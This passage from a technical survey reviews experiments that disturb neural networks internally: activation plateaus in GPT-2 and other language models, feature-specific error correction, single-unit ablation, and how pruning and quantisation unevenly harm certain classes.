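Most of the disturbances described so far enter a network with its input. Ruffini's Theorem 3 concerns a disturbance that starts at a single unit inside the network. It predicts that the disturbance will change the output of an efficient deep network for almost any input from a rare class. Experimenters have since disturbed activation vectors, single units and weights in trained networks.

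### Activation plateaus

A language model has one residual-stream vector for each token of a text. To disturb one, an experimenter runs the model normally and records the last token's vector after an early layer. The experimenter then runs the model again on the same text, replacing that vector with an altered copy and letting the remaining layers run as usual. Experimenters can measure how far the disturbance has spread by the distance between the two runs' vectors in a late layer, or by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

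Changing a vector's length can affect later layers even if its direction stays the same, so many experiments rotate the vector and keep its length fixed. These disturbances can be large, since a rotation of 40° moves the tip of the vector by 68% of its length.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated vectors after the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers while it processed texts of 10 tokens. When they rotated a vector in a random direction, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. The model is therefore insensitive around the vectors it produces. Novak and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in image classifiers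 around training images.

More realistic artificial vectors don't fully reproduce the plateaus either. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built some with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or latents, from a large dictionary. They chose latents that matched those of a real vector in frequency and in the angles between them. The resulting vectors still had less distinct plateaus than real ones, so a plateau seems to depend on which latents occur together.

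Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a vector in a straight line towards the vector that the model produces for another text, instead of rotating it in a random direction. They tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages. At 50 points along each line, they measured how far the final vector had moved, as a share of its total movement.

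This share rose almost steadily along the line in untrained models, but in trained models it stayed low at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues conclude that training divides the space of activation vectors into stable regions with sharp borders. In one small model, Qwen2-0.5B, a line between two dissimilar texts seemed to cross a single border, although hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along it. Counting switches, as Novak and colleagues did, can therefore greatly overstate how often a model's behaviour changes.

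Janiak and colleagues divided by the total change in output, so these curves show where along the line the output changes but not how much it changes in total. A flat stretch therefore requires a steep one elsewhere. If the share rises at a tenth of its average rate over 90% of the line, it must rise at about nine times the average rate over the rest. Training thus makes a model less sensitive in some places and more sensitive in others, relative to the total change.

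Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Later experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the method.

A disturbance can also persist through a network without changing its answer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes tests in which models read two sentences, one of them with noise or dropout applied to its activations. The models then answered an easy question, such as which sentence was about dogs. All of them answered perfectly until the disturbance passed a certain strength. Over a range of strengths below that limit, they could also report the disturbance, so some trace of it must have reached the output.

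### Layers that flatten plateaus and sharpen their edges

Plateaus become flatter, and the jump between them steeper, with each layer a disturbance passes through. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found this in *Activation plateaus* by moving vectors between pairs of texts in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and recording the response after every later layer. When they kept the number of layers between disturbance and measurement fixed, early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. Some pairs of texts produced no plateaus.

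A simple rule shows how repeated layers can shrink some differences and enlarge others. Suppose every layer replaces a value x between 0 and 1 with 3x² − 2x³:

| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The gap between 0.1 and 0.4 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while the smaller gap between 0.4 and 0.6 grows almost fivefold. This matches the version of Kenway's argument in which disturbances near a fixed point don't grow in any direction. The claim that layers multiply disturbances would then hold at the edge of a plateau but not inside it.

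In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, small networks inside each layer that process every token separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks constant while they moved the vector. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, but the curves changed little when they did the same with attention. The Jacobian norm of the MLP blocks also spiked at the edge of a plateau, and more of their units switched there.

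### Why crowded features would require error correction

Plateaus might exist because language models represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language, that the model represents as a direction in activation space. A space of 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, has room for only 768 perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

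Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. Heimersheim and Mendel use rough figures of 20,000 features, with about 100 active in any one vector. If the directions were random and every active feature had a strength of 1, two features would typically overlap by 1/√768, or 0.036. The overlaps with 100 active features would then add up to an error of about 0.36 in the measured strength of an absent feature. If layers passed such errors on and added their own, the errors could soon become larger than the signal.

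A network can prevent this by setting weak readings to zero and letting strong ones through. Such a filter would also produce plateaus, because a random disturbance is spread over thousands of features and pushes few of them past the threshold. A disturbance along one feature's direction is concentrated on that feature, so a smaller one is enough to pass the threshold. The network should therefore respond more to disturbances along feature directions than to equally large disturbances in other directions.

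Heimersheim and Mendel found some support for this prediction in GPT-2. Disturbances towards the vector of another real text, which should involve relatively few features, changed the output at smaller sizes than random disturbances did. Giglemiani and colleagues made the same comparison and found that the response rose fastest, on average, at a distance of 20.6 towards real vectors and 26.2 towards random ones.

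The result is weaker than it looks because it depends on which random directions serve as the comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim later wrote that this baseline might largely explain the difference in his earlier report. Lawrence, a reader commenting on that earlier report, also objected that its findings could arise without superposition. Heimersheim agreed in part but maintained that they still required some kind of error correction.

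### The shape of a plateau's edge

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, test the prediction more directly by comparing disturbances along one candidate feature with disturbances along mixtures of two. Most of their candidates came from matched pairs of texts. To get a gender direction, for example, they subtracted the model's vector for "She ran home" from its vector for "He ran home" and averaged the differences over 30 pairs. The 33 "contrastive" directions they built this way cover 14 concepts (such as wealth and verb tense), 10 human languages and 9 programming languages.

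They rotated vectors at layer 2, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved. For each direction, they took the median response over 30 short texts. They defined the edge of the plateau as the point where this response reached half the maximum for the less responsive of the two directions. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

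Let x₀ and y₀ be the sizes at which disturbances along each direction alone reach the edge, and let x and y be the two components of a mixed disturbance that just reaches it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim look for the exponent p that best fits

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the edge is an ellipse, and a mixture reaches it at the same size as a pure disturbance, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. If p is greater than 2, the edge bulges outward and mixtures have to be larger to reach it. As p becomes very large, the edge approaches a square, because each direction has a separate threshold.

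When p is 2, a network can't be more sensitive to every feature than to everything that isn't a feature. If it were equally sensitive to two features, it would be equally sensitive to all mixtures of them, including mixtures that represent only interference. If it were more sensitive to one of the features, it would also be more sensitive to some mixtures than to the other feature.

The fitted exponents for Gemma-2-9B appear below. The last column, calculated from the median, gives the extra size that an even mixture needs to reach the edge when both directions are equally sensitive:

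| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

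MELBO searches for directions that produce the largest response, and principal components are the directions in which activation vectors vary most. The differences between random texts are the most demanding comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed them the same way as the contrastive directions, but from texts with no concept in common. This addresses the problem with the earlier baselines.

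The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It held under changes to the layers, the threshold size, the source of the texts and the measure of the response, with median exponents between 2.11 and 2.50. The exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as contrastive directions were gradually turned towards random ones.

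A 5% difference in size is small for a mechanism meant to separate features from interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the true exponent is higher, because their candidates match the model's real features only approximately. They checked this with a small artificial network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has hidden units. Along its known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in language models. However, the artificial network's activation function, the cube of tanh, flattens small values by design. The check therefore shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but not how strong it is in a language model.

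An exponent above 2 has other possible explanations. Training might create broad plateaus for reasons unrelated to interference. Real activation vectors might lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, with later layers pulling stray vectors back onto it. The fit doesn't establish superposition either, since a network with fewer features than dimensions could also have a separate threshold for each feature. A high exponent also doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

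### Removing single units

Theorem 3 is about individual units, and a plateau in the space of whole vectors doesn't show how much each unit matters. To test this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set units to zero one after another in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map (the units that apply the same filter across an image) as one unit. Their networks had 2 hidden layers for MNIST, 11 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 layers for ImageNet.

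As units were removed, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. They were also more sensitive to Gaussian noise in all units at once. Even among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout and the same correct labels, the five that generalised best tolerated the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

Morcos and colleagues explain this by description length. Memorised labels have no short description, so storing them takes up more of a network's capacity, and a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. This partly agrees with Ruffini's argument. For networks of the same size, memorising makes the function more complex, which raises the efficiency ratio, and the units do become more critical, as Theorem 3 would suggest. But Ruffini expected this fragility in networks that compute "deep" functions,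 which have short descriptions. He expected each unit to affect only a few entries when the function amounts to a look-up table, whereas in these experiments the networks with the most table-like functions were the most fragile.

Redundancy can hide how much a network depends on its units. In networks trained with dropout on MNIST, removing units did little harm until the fraction removed exceeded the fraction dropped during training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorising network could withstand dropout by copying information to just enough other units. The majority vote of 101 identical networks, described earlier as a counterexample to Theorem 3, works in the same way.

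The damage also depends on what replaces the unit's value. In CIFAR-10 networks, fixing feature maps at their average values did more harm than setting them to zero. Pochinkov (2024) proposes setting a unit to its most common value and compares ablation methods by how much they harm a model's performance.

*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) measures a unit's sensitivity by the smallest change to its value that alters the predicted class. For a unit that feeds directly into the logits, this is the leading class's margin over another class divided by the difference between the unit's weights to the two classes. In the example network from the first section, A leads B by 2 at the input (1, 2). The unit h₂ has weights 1 to A and −1 to B, so lowering it by 1 makes the logits equal. The unit h₁ has the same weight to both classes, so no change to it can alter the prediction.

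In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, the units in the last hidden layer differed greatly in importance. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while removing the least sensitive units, nearly half of the total, made almost no difference. Theorem 3 assumes an efficient network, so these results don't refute it, but they show that it doesn't describe this network. They also suggest that ordinary training leaves a lot of spare capacity.

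Disturbances of the input can also act through some of the sensitive units. Suri and Evans searched for small image changes that would push one chosen unit past its critical value. Targeting the most sensitive unit made the normally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassify 33% of images. Targeting each of the 16 most sensitive units in turn raised this to 97.7%, about the same as an ordinary attack on the whole network.

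Morcos and colleagues found that units that respond to only one class were no more important than others. The correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in MNIST networks and −0.43 in CIFAR-10 networks. But they measured damage by the loss over all test images, so removing a unit that matters only for a rare class with 1% of the images could ruin performance on that class and hardly affect the total.

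### Pruning, quantisation and rare classes

Engineers regularly disturb a network's weights to make it smaller. Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and quantisation stores all weights with fewer digits. Overall accuracy often barely changes, but accuracy on a few classes can fall sharply.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. These are their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

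| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant difference | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

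The test counts a class when a difference that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would be counted even if compression affected all classes equally. The figures for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are therefore close to chance, while those for heavy pruning are far above it. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

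The last column counts images for which the compressed and uncompressed networks have different most common predictions. Networks with 16-bit weights were almost exactly as accurate as the originals but differed from them on about 2,000 images. So at mild levels of pruning, many of the changed predictions may be on images that were already close calls.

Uncompressed networks also struggled with the changed images, classifying only 40% of a sample correctly. Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. Of the changed images, 44% required a distinction between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The label was wrong or impossible to determine from the image for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others.

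Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images, so the uneven losses there mainly reflect differences in difficulty and don't show that rarity makes a class more vulnerable to pruning.

Pruned networks were also more sensitive than unpruned ones to changes in the input, including blur, noise and fog, and the effect grew with the level of pruning. We would expect this if spare capacity protects a network. The test of Theorem 3 proposed earlier is different, because it requires the pruned network to keep the same function and the experimenter to disturb its remaining units.

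Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mechanism that does involve frequency. If pruning changes the weights by a total length s, they show that the average loss of a group of examples rises by at most about

g × s + ½ × λ × s².

Here g is the length of the gradient of the group's loss, which measures how steeply that loss changes with the weights, and λ is the largest curvature of the same loss.

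Small groups tend to have larger gradients. Training stops changing the weights when the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the groups' gradients must cancel after weighting by group size. If two groups supply 99% and 1% of the data, the small group's gradient must be 99 times as long as the large one's. With more groups, only the total has to cancel, so cancellation alone doesn't guarantee that a smaller group has a larger gradient. If a network fits every example almost perfectly, all the gradients are close to zero and the difference hardly matters.

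The curvature depends on how close the examples are to the decision boundary. For a two-class network, Tran and colleagues derive an upper limit on λ that contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is now the predicted probability of a class. This factor is largest when the network is undecided. Groups with many uncertain predictions can therefore lose more when the weights change.

The Gaussian example from the previous section shows why the boundary matters. With 1% of the data in the rare class, the best boundary misclassifies 20% of that class and 0.08% of the common one. Suppose pruning shifts the boundary by 0.2 towards the rare class. The error rate then rises to 26% for the rare class and falls to 0.04% for the common one, while overall accuracy drops by only 0.02 percentage points.

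Tran and colleagues tested the mechanism with a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of faces into five ethnic groups. The largest class, "White", made up 42% of the images, and the smallest, "Others", made up 7%. Before pruning, "Others" already had lower accuracy and a larger gradient. As the researchers removed more weights, its accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy for "White" stayed steady, then rose at high levels of pruning.

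These results fit the theory, but the formula gives an upper limit for small changes to the weights, and removing most of a network's weights is a large change. The comparison also doesn't separate how rare a class is from how hard it is to recognise. "Others" combines people who don't fit the remaining four categories, so it would probably be hard to recognise even if it had as many images as "White".
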